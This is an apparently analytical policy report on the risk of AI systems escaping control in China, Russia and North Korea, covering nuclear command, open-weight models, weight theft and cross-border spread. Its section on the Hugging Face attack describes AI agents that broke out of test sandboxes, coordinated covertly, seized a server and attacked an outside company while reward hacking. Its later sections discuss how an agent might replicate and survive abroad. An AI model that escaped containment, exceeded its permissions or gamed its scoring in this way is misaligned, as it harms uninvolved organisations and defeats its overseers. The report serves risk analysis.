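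Those articles predate modern agents, but Chinese military writers have since expressed similar doubts. The Washington Times (2023) reported that in April 2023 two PLA researchers called ChatGPT a "black-box model" that might harm its users. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) says that PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, has acknowledged that autonomous decision-making may perform poorly on a fast-changing battlefield. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force finds that Chinese military publications consistently argue that human commanders should make the final decisions and take responsibility for them.

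This sounds like an army that cares about control. Commanders have a strong practical reason for caution, because a weapon that ignores orders is useless to them and could kill their own soldiers. But these writers worry most about unreliable weapons and bad advice, and an army could guard against both without noticing that a capable AI agent was hiding its actions.

The party may trust its officers even less than software. Xi has purged many senior commanders, and War on the Rocks argues that both the purges and the turn to AI are attempts to keep control of an army whose competence he doubts. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption among senior officers persists, the leadership could adopt AI in command partly to guard against disloyalty. In that case, officers who insist that people must make the decisions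 might be trying to protect their own jobs.

War would also test these principles. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on what machines may decide, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machines' recommendations. If a system identifies 200 targets an hour and one officer has to approve them all, he has 18 seconds for each, so he can do little more than click "yes" even though he is technically in control.

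China is not known to have published a military regulation on who must approve autonomous weapons and how to test them. The nearest thing is a 2022 paper to the UN, in which China called for a ban on autonomous weapons with five characteristics: they are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expect. The last characteristic comes close to loss of control. But if a weapon must have all five to fall under the ban, an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

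### Russia

Russia's AI companies are well behind the leading American and Chinese ones. The state-controlled bank Sber develops the GigaChat models, and the technology company Yandex develops its own. In November 2025 Sber released the weights of a model with about 700 billion parameters, which is about as large as DeepSeek's V3 but not necessarily as capable. Since 2022, Western sanctions have made it harder for Russian companies to buy advanced chips, though some still reach them through other countries.

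Some Russian models start from Chinese ones. Yandex said in 2025 that it had built YandexGPT 5 Pro from an Alibaba Qwen model, and T-Bank built T-Pro 2.0 on another, so both models may have inherited Qwen's faults. Russia could also suddenly acquire more dangerous abilities if a Chinese company published the weights of a stronger model.

Russia has weak safety rules for AI. Its main statement of principles, a code of ethics that leading companies signed in 2021, is voluntary and applies only to civilian systems. The Defence Ministry set up an AI department in 2022, and Russia has told the UN that the ministry adopted a policy that year on developing and using weapons with AI. The policy is some evidence of internal rules, but outsiders cannot tell whether commanders who ignored them would face consequences.

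The best evidence of what Russia's military uses comes from recovered weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that carried a small Nvidia computer and could search for targets by itself. Ukraine has a wartime interest in portraying Russian weapons as alarming, but its engineers can take a captured drone apart, which makes this better evidence than a procurement notice. Russia has good reason to want such drones, because jamming can cut the link between an ordinary drone and its pilot.

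Russia has resisted new international rules on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it voted against a UN resolution on them, arguing that the text undermined talks already under way in another UN forum, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. China abstained.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union gave its Perimeter system a much larger role in military decisions than any of these drones has. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 and was built so that the country could retaliate even if a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. The fullest public accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

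In these accounts, the leaders switch the system on during a crisis, which authorises a launch in advance. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shocks in the ground. If the system detects explosions and can no longer communicate with the military leadership, launch authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can launch rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

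Accounts differ on whether the officers are necessary. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, while some others describe Perimeter as able to launch without human involvement. Its present condition is also unclear. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty, but he did not say how much of the original design remained. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025, and Trump then said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

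Yarynich thought that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who sees an uncertain warning of incoming missiles may feel he has to fire before they destroy his own. If he knows that retaliation will happen anyway, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. This argument is good if the sensors work and the officers would question a false alarm, but much weaker if nobody is there to question it.

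Perimeter is automated, but it is not advanced AI. Engineers wrote its rules in advance, and it does not learn new ones or look for other ways to reach a goal. The engineers can list the conditions for a launch and consider what might meet them by mistake, such as an explosion during a communications breakdown. A modern model doing the same job might weigh thousands of clues in ways nobody could fully explain, and might behave differently in a war than in tests.

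A simple machine can be extremely dangerous if it is connected to nuclear weapons. In the Safety Report's terms, Perimeter has very little capability and no inclination to resist its operators, but an enormous opportunity to do harm. A state far behind the frontier of AI could therefore cause a catastrophe with simple automation.

### North Korea

North Korea publishes some AI research. In a 2024 study for 38 North, a website about the country, Hyuk Kim found work on nuclear reactor safety and on a war-game simulation that used reinforcement learning. The government set up an AI research institute in 2013, and leading universities teach the subject. In 2025 state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones with AI and called for AI to be a top priority. State media did not show what the AI did, and drones with ordinary guidance software could look much the same in pictures.

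North Koreans' use of foreign AI is better documented. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2024 that a North Korean hacking group had used language models to research experts on the country and to draft material for phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at foreign companies, including work they seemed unable to do without it. These are cases of misuse, not control failures, because the models did what their users wanted.

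North Korea's main obstacle is a lack of computing power. UN sanctions have banned exports of computers and most other electrical equipment to the country since 2017, its industry cannot make advanced chips, and it is short of electricity. It could smuggle in some chips or rent servers abroad under false names, and it has money to spend. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in 2025. It might get a few powerful servers this way, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in one place, which would be very hard to obtain and power in secret.

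Running an existing model takes far fewer resources than training one. North Korean hackers could download an open-weight Chinese model, remove its safeguards and instruct it to steal from a cryptocurrency exchange. If they gave it broad permissions and monitored it poorly, it might attack systems they had not intended to target. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it is a more realistic concern than North Korea developing a superintelligence.

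North Korea's nuclear law is more worrying than its AI research. The law, passed in September 2022, requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. It does not describe the mechanism. Officers may have standing orders to fire, or the country may have or want a system like Perimeter. Either way, a false report that Kim was under attack could start a nuclear war, whether it came from a frightened officer, a faulty sensor or an AI model.

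### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's own summary included the same point. This was a change in China's position. Two months earlier, China had not signed a summit agreement on military AI that contained similar language, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

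Kommersant's *Нельзя доверять интеллекту* ("Intelligence cannot be trusted") points out that the agreement was oral and that each government described it in its own press release. The agreement has no inspections and covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still analyse the satellite images that persuade a president to launch. If such a system checked for incoming missiles once a second and was wrong once in ten million checks, it would raise about three false alarms a year. A person would still make the decision each time, but within a few minutes and with the system reporting that the attack was real.

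In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Human control is useful only if the person has enough time and independent information to disagree with the system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged China and the United States to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they do not use the term for very different arrangements, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

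Trump and Xi partly renewed the commitment on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons, but weaker because, according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included it. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

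Russia has not joined the 2024 statement. Kommersant reported that Washington had asked all five officially recognised nuclear powers to make the same commitment, but that talks never began because of the war in Ukraine. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az cites a South China Morning Post report from shortly before the Shenzhen summit that American, Chinese and Russian officials were discussing AI in nuclear command. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin then issued a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists four points in the declaration, none of them about AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* says that the three leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but does not quote the pledge. Putin said that nobody would be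 forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

UN votes are a poor guide to what these governments do with their weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. Russia and North Korea voted against, but so did the United States, Britain and France, and China abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The American government says that a person must stay "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, according to Liang's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024). Its vote therefore cannot simply mean that it wants AI to make those decisions, and Russia's vote should not be read that way either.

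### What the Pentagon publishes

The United States is more open about its rules for autonomous weapons than any of the three authoritarian states. Its main policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, is public. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. A law passed in 2024 also requires regular reports to Congress on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

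| | United States | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Full directive published | Position papers for the UN, but no known public directive | Policy described to the UN | None known |
| Nuclear use | Policy of keeping a human in the loop, and the 2024 statement | The 2024 statement | Has not joined the 2024 statement | Law provides for an automatic strike if command is in danger |
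| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against | Against |

The directive has important gaps. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The reviews are mostly secret. The department is also expanding its use of these weapons, and in September 2026 it announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. But the directive is public, so a senator or journalist can compare it with what the military does and ask who signed a waiver, while a Chinese journalist has no comparable text to use.

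A published directive would not necessarily make the PLA's weapons safer, and unpublished Chinese rules might be stricter than the American ones. The 59 articles in CSET's survey are some evidence against stricter unpublished rules, because experts who thought the army had strong testing rules would have had less reason to complain about them.

### Evidence that would change the assessment

No public evidence shows that a military programme in China, Russia or North Korea has lost control of an advanced AI system. This is only slightly reassuring, because such a failure would probably be kept secret. The evidence makes it likely that the PLA faces the same faults as the companies whose models it uses. For Russia and North Korea, the more immediate danger is giving simple automation or somebody else's model too much power over weapons.

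China's secret projects would be a much greater concern if there were evidence of a large military training programme, such as a PLA data centre with as many advanced chips as a leading company uses, or a military model that outperformed the public ones. It would be more serious still if an AI agent kept hacking after Beijing had tried to stop it, though outsiders might not be able to tell that Beijing had tried.

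China could ease some concern without revealing how its weapons work. It could publish its testing rules, name the office that can stop a project, and release a yearly count of incidents in which a military AI system exceeded its orders. Procurement notices might be informative even if the government said nothing. If the PLA started buying software that monitors agents on its cyber ranges and cuts them off when they stray, that would be good evidence that it takes the problem seriously, though it might also mean that an agent had already strayed.

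Russia could join the 2024 statement in writing and confirm that Perimeter cannot launch without its duty officers. The Perimeter claim would be hard to verify, but a false one would carry some risk for Moscow because former officers have talked about the system before. North Korea is unlikely to disclose anything useful, so changes in the assessment will probably depend on evidence from defectors, captured equipment and the companies whose models its hackers use.

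## How a failure could cross borders

An AI system can do harm in another country by acting over the internet. A model's faults can also spread abroad when its developer publishes its weights or somebody steals them. Agents have already broken into outside organisations' systems, and copies of Chinese models run all over the world. But there is no known case of a model keeping itself running abroad after its developer tried to stop it.

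### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents attacking another organisation involves an American developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack, using sandboxes meant to cut the agents off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that the site might hold solutions to their test.

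The trouble had begun two months earlier, according to OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In May, agents in training started leaving notes for one another on a server that OpenAI had provided only to supply them with software. By 26 May some of them had used it to reach the internet, and in late June agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

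From 11 to 13 July they ran code on 41 units of Hugging Face's data-processing system, gained administrator access to one group of its computers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also attacked one other outside service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led it to respond earlier.

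Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had already contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement when OpenAI first noticed something suspicious on 19 July. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

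OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that apart from a few deletions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it. This was reward hacking, and it went so far that the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

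The agents were looking for answers, regardless of which country the answers were in. OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare portal a few weeks earlier did cross a border. The attack on Hugging Face could have spread much further, because developers everywhere download models from the site. The company found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. If they had, people in dozens of countries might have installed the altered files.

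This was a control failure but not loss of control, since the models ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could stop them once it knew. Hugging Face removed the agents from its own network without help, but only OpenAI could keep them from attacking somebody else. If the agents had belonged to a secret programme in another country, the victims would have had to hope that the programme's staff noticed and were willing to switch them off.

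A Chinese AI agent would also have to get past China's internet filters, which block many foreign websites, including Hugging Face. But the filters exist mainly to stop people from reading forbidden pages, and Chinese companies can get approved connections abroad. An agent that can break out of a sandbox can probably get around the filters too. Alibaba's ROME already opened a channel to an outside address during training.

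### Flaws in downloaded models

A company that runs its own closed model can withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it went back to the old version within days. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, because users can run their own copies. It could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it, and it does not know who all its users are. Many of them run versions that other people have adapted, and may not know which model theirs came from.

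An open-weight developer is also less likely to find out about a flaw. Suppose a model deletes the wrong files once in every 100,000 tasks, and 5,000 organisations each give it 200 tasks a day. There would be about ten accidents a day, each in a different place. Each organisation would probably blame bad luck or a careless employee. A company that ran the model on its own servers would have records of all ten accidents and could look for a pattern.

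Local staff can deal with scattered accidents like these. It would be much worse if something made many copies of the same AI fail at once, such as a particular date or a piece of text that spread quickly online. Each copy would still have an operator who could turn it off, but hospitals, banks and shops would all need the same few specialists at the same time.

The number of people at risk is hard to estimate because nobody has a reliable count of the copies in use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. That figure is more than a year old, but *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) described Alibaba's Qwen as one of the most downloaded open-weight model families in the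 world. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. One company's automated system may download the same model a thousand times, while a cloud provider may download it once and serve a million customers. Amazon's cloud service offers Z.ai's models, for example, so some American businesses use them without downloading anything.

### How well Kimi K3 can hack

The harm that a misbehaving copy could do depends partly on how well it can hack. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Because K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate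 could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and asked them to turn each one into a working attack. The most serious outcome is an attack that lets the hacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 did so for none.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test used a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a bank's network would probably be much harder to break into, though a small clinic's might not be.

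The testers told K3 to attack, so this result is more relevant to criminal misuse than to runaway agents. Such misuse is already happening. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. But the same abilities would determine how far an agent got if it started attacking systems without instructions. On these figures, a Chinese agent would have been less likely than OpenAI's to get into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but Chinese models lag by about half a year, so they may soon match what OpenAI's agent could do then.

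### Why developers publish their weights

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack is a good example of why open weights are useful. The guardrails on other companies' models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, but GLM-5.2 helped the staff put about 17,600 recorded events in order. Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, so the investigation did not send the stolen passwords and keys in those records outside the company.

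The same quality makes GLM-5.2 useful to hackers, since it helps users without requiring them to prove who they are. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. That may be the better arrangement for a well-known company, but a hospital in Malaysia might wait weeks for approval during an attack.

Chinese developers have their own reasons to publish their models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, trace the story to the autumn of 2022, when Washington restricted exports of the best chips to China and, a month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies were suddenly behind and short of computing power. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that publishing helps such companies attract investors and staff. It also lets customers run the models on their own chips,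 which matters to a company without enough chips to both serve them and train its next model. China gains influence and goodwill, and the low prices hurt OpenAI and Anthropic.

### China's debate about limiting release

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks Beijing could stop its companies from publishing model weights whenever it wanted. He infers that officials did not consider the risks of models such as Kimi K3 unacceptable.

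He doubts that they are worried about dissidents. The best models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to organise a revolt would still have to reach people through platforms that the state monitors closely. He thinks a cyberattack on China, or proof that a model could help make a new pathogen, would be more likely to change their minds.

Several Chinese experts have also told Webster that American companies will probably be the first to encounter loss of control, because their models are ahead. Chinese officials could then block the next domestic release before it did any harm. This plan is sensible, but it depends on Americans reporting their failures quickly. OpenAI took about 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If Chinese models are six months behind, a similar delay would use up almost half the lag. Blocking the next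 release also wouldn't affect models that are already out, and a Chinese model might have a fault that no American one has.

Chinese officials began private talks on AI export limits in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The commerce ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

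On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a guide by the law firm Akin, lists the exports that the controls would ban outright, including high-performance agents used in defence or core government systems, and AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

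For the most advanced models, exporters would need a licence to send the weights, source code or design abroad. A model would fall under this rule if it met any one of three conditions:

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None (the largest had used about a fifth of that) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
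| A place in the world's top ten on some measure of performance, use, safety or efficiency | Depends on whose ranking officials use |

The figures for the first two conditions come from ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data. A developer could avoid the second condition by building a slightly smaller model, but models are getting larger. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

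These rules would not end open release. They do not cover weights that are already public. In published answers to reporters, the ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases, which would let a company export almost as soon as it had filed the paperwork. A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases, according to a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration, open release and overseas licensing"). Companies would not need a licence to sell access to a model that stays on servers in China.

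The ministry said the controls were partly meant to guard against technology getting out of control or spreading improperly, and to "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But none of the conditions measures whether a model obeys its operators. Safety is one of the rankings that count, so a company could even need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world. ChinaTalk's analysis puts the rule on advanced models among those that seem intended mainly to protect intellectual property.

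The rule would give Beijing a record of who is about to publish what, and a chance to refuse. That could be very useful if officials learned in time that a model was dangerous. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the controls as a proposal.

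Chinese companies have started to restrict their models anyway. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. An agent that is bad at hacking can do less damage if it escapes, so these reductions lower the risk from loss of control as well as from crime. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls the approach a good but imperfect compromise.

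When a company withholds a model's weights, outsiders can no longer examine the model. If a company reserved a version with full hacking abilities for customers inside China, foreigners would be testing a weaker model than the one most likely to cause trouble.

### Stolen weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose them to a thief. Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

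| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Most operations to which those states give top priority |

The highest security level in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* is meant to stop an attacker with about a thousand skilled people, years to prepare and a budget of up to $1 billion. According to the report, no company could reach that level without help from its government.

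Companies rarely say which level they have reached. Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but under its policy the new standard was not meant to stop trusted employees with very broad access, or states that specifically targeted the company. That corresponds to roughly level 3. The Hugging Face incident raises doubts about OpenAI's security at the time, since the company's own agents took over a server inside its research network and kept control for more than a week. Such an agent is a new kind of insider threat, similar to a disloyal employee but able to work around the clock.

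There is no well-established public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. In the known leaks, people with legitimate access passed the files on. Someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing another kind of secret, files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. A state that stole weights would not announce it, so there may be thefts that nobody has discovered.

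Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. It does not require the original model's weights, though it is often confused with theft. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. If the accusation is true, the companies broke Anthropic's rules but did not get a copy of Claude.

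A stolen model has all the faults of the original, whereas a distilled one is a new model that may have picked up only some of them. To study how traits pass between models, Cloud and colleagues gave one model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025). The second model became fond of owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked only when both models had started from the same or a very similar base, so a hidden fault would be less likely to pass in this way from Claude to a DeepSeek model than from one version of DeepSeek to another.

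### What a thief would not get

Many of the safeguards on a closed model are separate from its weights. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI puts around its public products. Someone who stole a model's weights would also be running it without such safeguards. The thief would also lack the engineers who had watched the model for months and knew, for example, about its tendency to tamper with its own logs. If the stolen model was unfinished, its developer might not have found its worst faults yet.

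A state with many good engineers could make up for some of this. It might also be more careful with a stolen model than with its own, in case the developer had planted something in it. But secrecy would limit how many people could work on the problem, and a government that stole a model to catch up with a rival would be in a hurry to use it.

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario by a group of AI forecasters, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a made-up American company, early in 2027. China's leading developer uses the stolen model to speed up its own research. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which do little damage. With China close behind, the Americans find it harder to slow down when a later model shows signs of deceiving them. The scenario illustrates how a theft could make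 both countries less careful, though it is not evidence that one will happen.

Thieves can also steal AI models from authoritarian states. So far they have had little reason to, because Chinese companies give away many of their best models. That would change if more companies followed Alibaba and kept their weights private. American intelligence agencies and criminals would then want the models.

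Authoritarian governments are not always good at keeping secrets. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people. In February 2024 somebody published internal files from i-Soon, a company that hacks for China's security services. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database of users' chats and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. None of these leaks included AI model weights, but they suggest that a dangerous model might not stay inside a Chinese ministry, even if the ministry wanted to keep it there.

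### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how software can do damage far from where it began. America's National Security Agency had developed a method of breaking into Windows computers and kept it secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the method and published it in April. In May, hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later linked the hackers to North Korea. The program copied itself from one computer to the next and infected more than 200,000 in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts.

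North Korea could not easily have developed such a method itself. It used a tool that one of the world's most capable agencies, working for a much richer and less reckless government, had lost control of. A stolen or leaked AI model could spread in the same way.

Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry appeared, but many organisations had not installed it. Likewise, releasing a corrected version of an open-weight model does not ensure that users replace the old one. WannaCry happened to have a weakness that made it easy to stop. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, and most copies stopped spreading. A capable AI agent might not have such a weakness, and if it did, it could look for a way around it.

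NotPetya followed in June 2017. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it destroyed data on the computers it reached. It also infected foreign companies with offices in Ukraine and spread through their internal networks to other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The American government put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya even hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company.

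By that estimate, NotPetya did several times the damage that Stix and colleagues set as the threshold for bounded loss of control. It was a simple program with no intelligence, and people released it on purpose. It is uncertain whether Russia expected it to spread so far, but borders did not protect companies whose computers were connected across them.

### Why an AI model spreads less easily

A large AI model is too big to run on most Windows computers, unlike WannaCry, which could run on almost any that it infected. WannaCry took up less than 4 megabytes. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte even if each parameter is stored in half a byte, more than 250,000 times as much. Copying the model over an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second office connection would take about 22 hours.

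The model would then need somewhere to run. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have just over 1.1 terabytes of memory between them, could barely hold it. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about as much power as eight American homes. Almost none of the 200,000 computers that WannaCry infected could have run such a model. Owners of suitable servers usually monitor their use closely, because every idle or stolen hour costs them money.

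Scarce hardware limits how many copies of an AI can run, but even one copy can attack distant computers over the internet. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's computers, without moving their model there. An agent could also write and release a small program like WannaCry. The program would spread without any special hardware, although it could not think for itself. Smaller models also keep improving, so an agent that needs eight expensive chips today may need only one in a few years.

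### Signs that a model could survive abroad

METR researchers found no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable AI systems spreading on a large scale without human control (*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, 2024). Such systems could earn money by fraud and run on many scattered computers, which would make them hard to find. The argument was about future systems, and the best models in the British government's 2025 tests still had trouble copying themselves to new computers and staying there.

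A more convincing demonstration would test all the stages together. Testers could build a closed imitation of the internet, including cloud companies, banks and businesses, and start an agent there with no money and only the computer it was running on. A team of defenders would then try to find it and switch it off. Assuming a server rents for $25 an hour, each copy would need $600 a day. An agent still running after a month without help from the testers would have earned or stolen at least $18,000 and survived the defenders' efforts to stop it. The Fudan experiment tested much less, because researchers told the models to replicate and supplied the machines.

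The first sign might be a cloud company in Singapore finding an AI model running on a server rented by a customer it can't identify. That alone would prove little, because criminals also rent servers under false names, and anyone can run an open-weight model. Investigators would have to trace the payments and login records to see whether a person was controlling it. If they found nobody, shut the server down, and discovered a few days later that the same agent was running in another country on a server it had rented in advance, that would be strong evidence that no person was in control.

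## What political upheaval could do to AI systems

No regime with frontier AI has collapsed, so fears about what would happen rest on reasoning and on analogies with other dangerous technologies. In the failures described so far, someone was clearly in charge of the AI. OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody disputed its right to do so. After a coup or during a civil war, there might be nobody with both the power and the undisputed right to switch an AI off.

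During political upheaval, people could copy or sell an AI system's weights, it could be unclear who has the authority to shut the system down, and a threatened ruler could give AI more power or skip its safety tests. An AI failure could also start the upheaval.

### Copies of the weights

The closest precedent is the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union had 30,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up in 1991, and its territory soon became 15 countries, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). This left Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus with the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world, according to DTRA's *With Courage and Persistence*.

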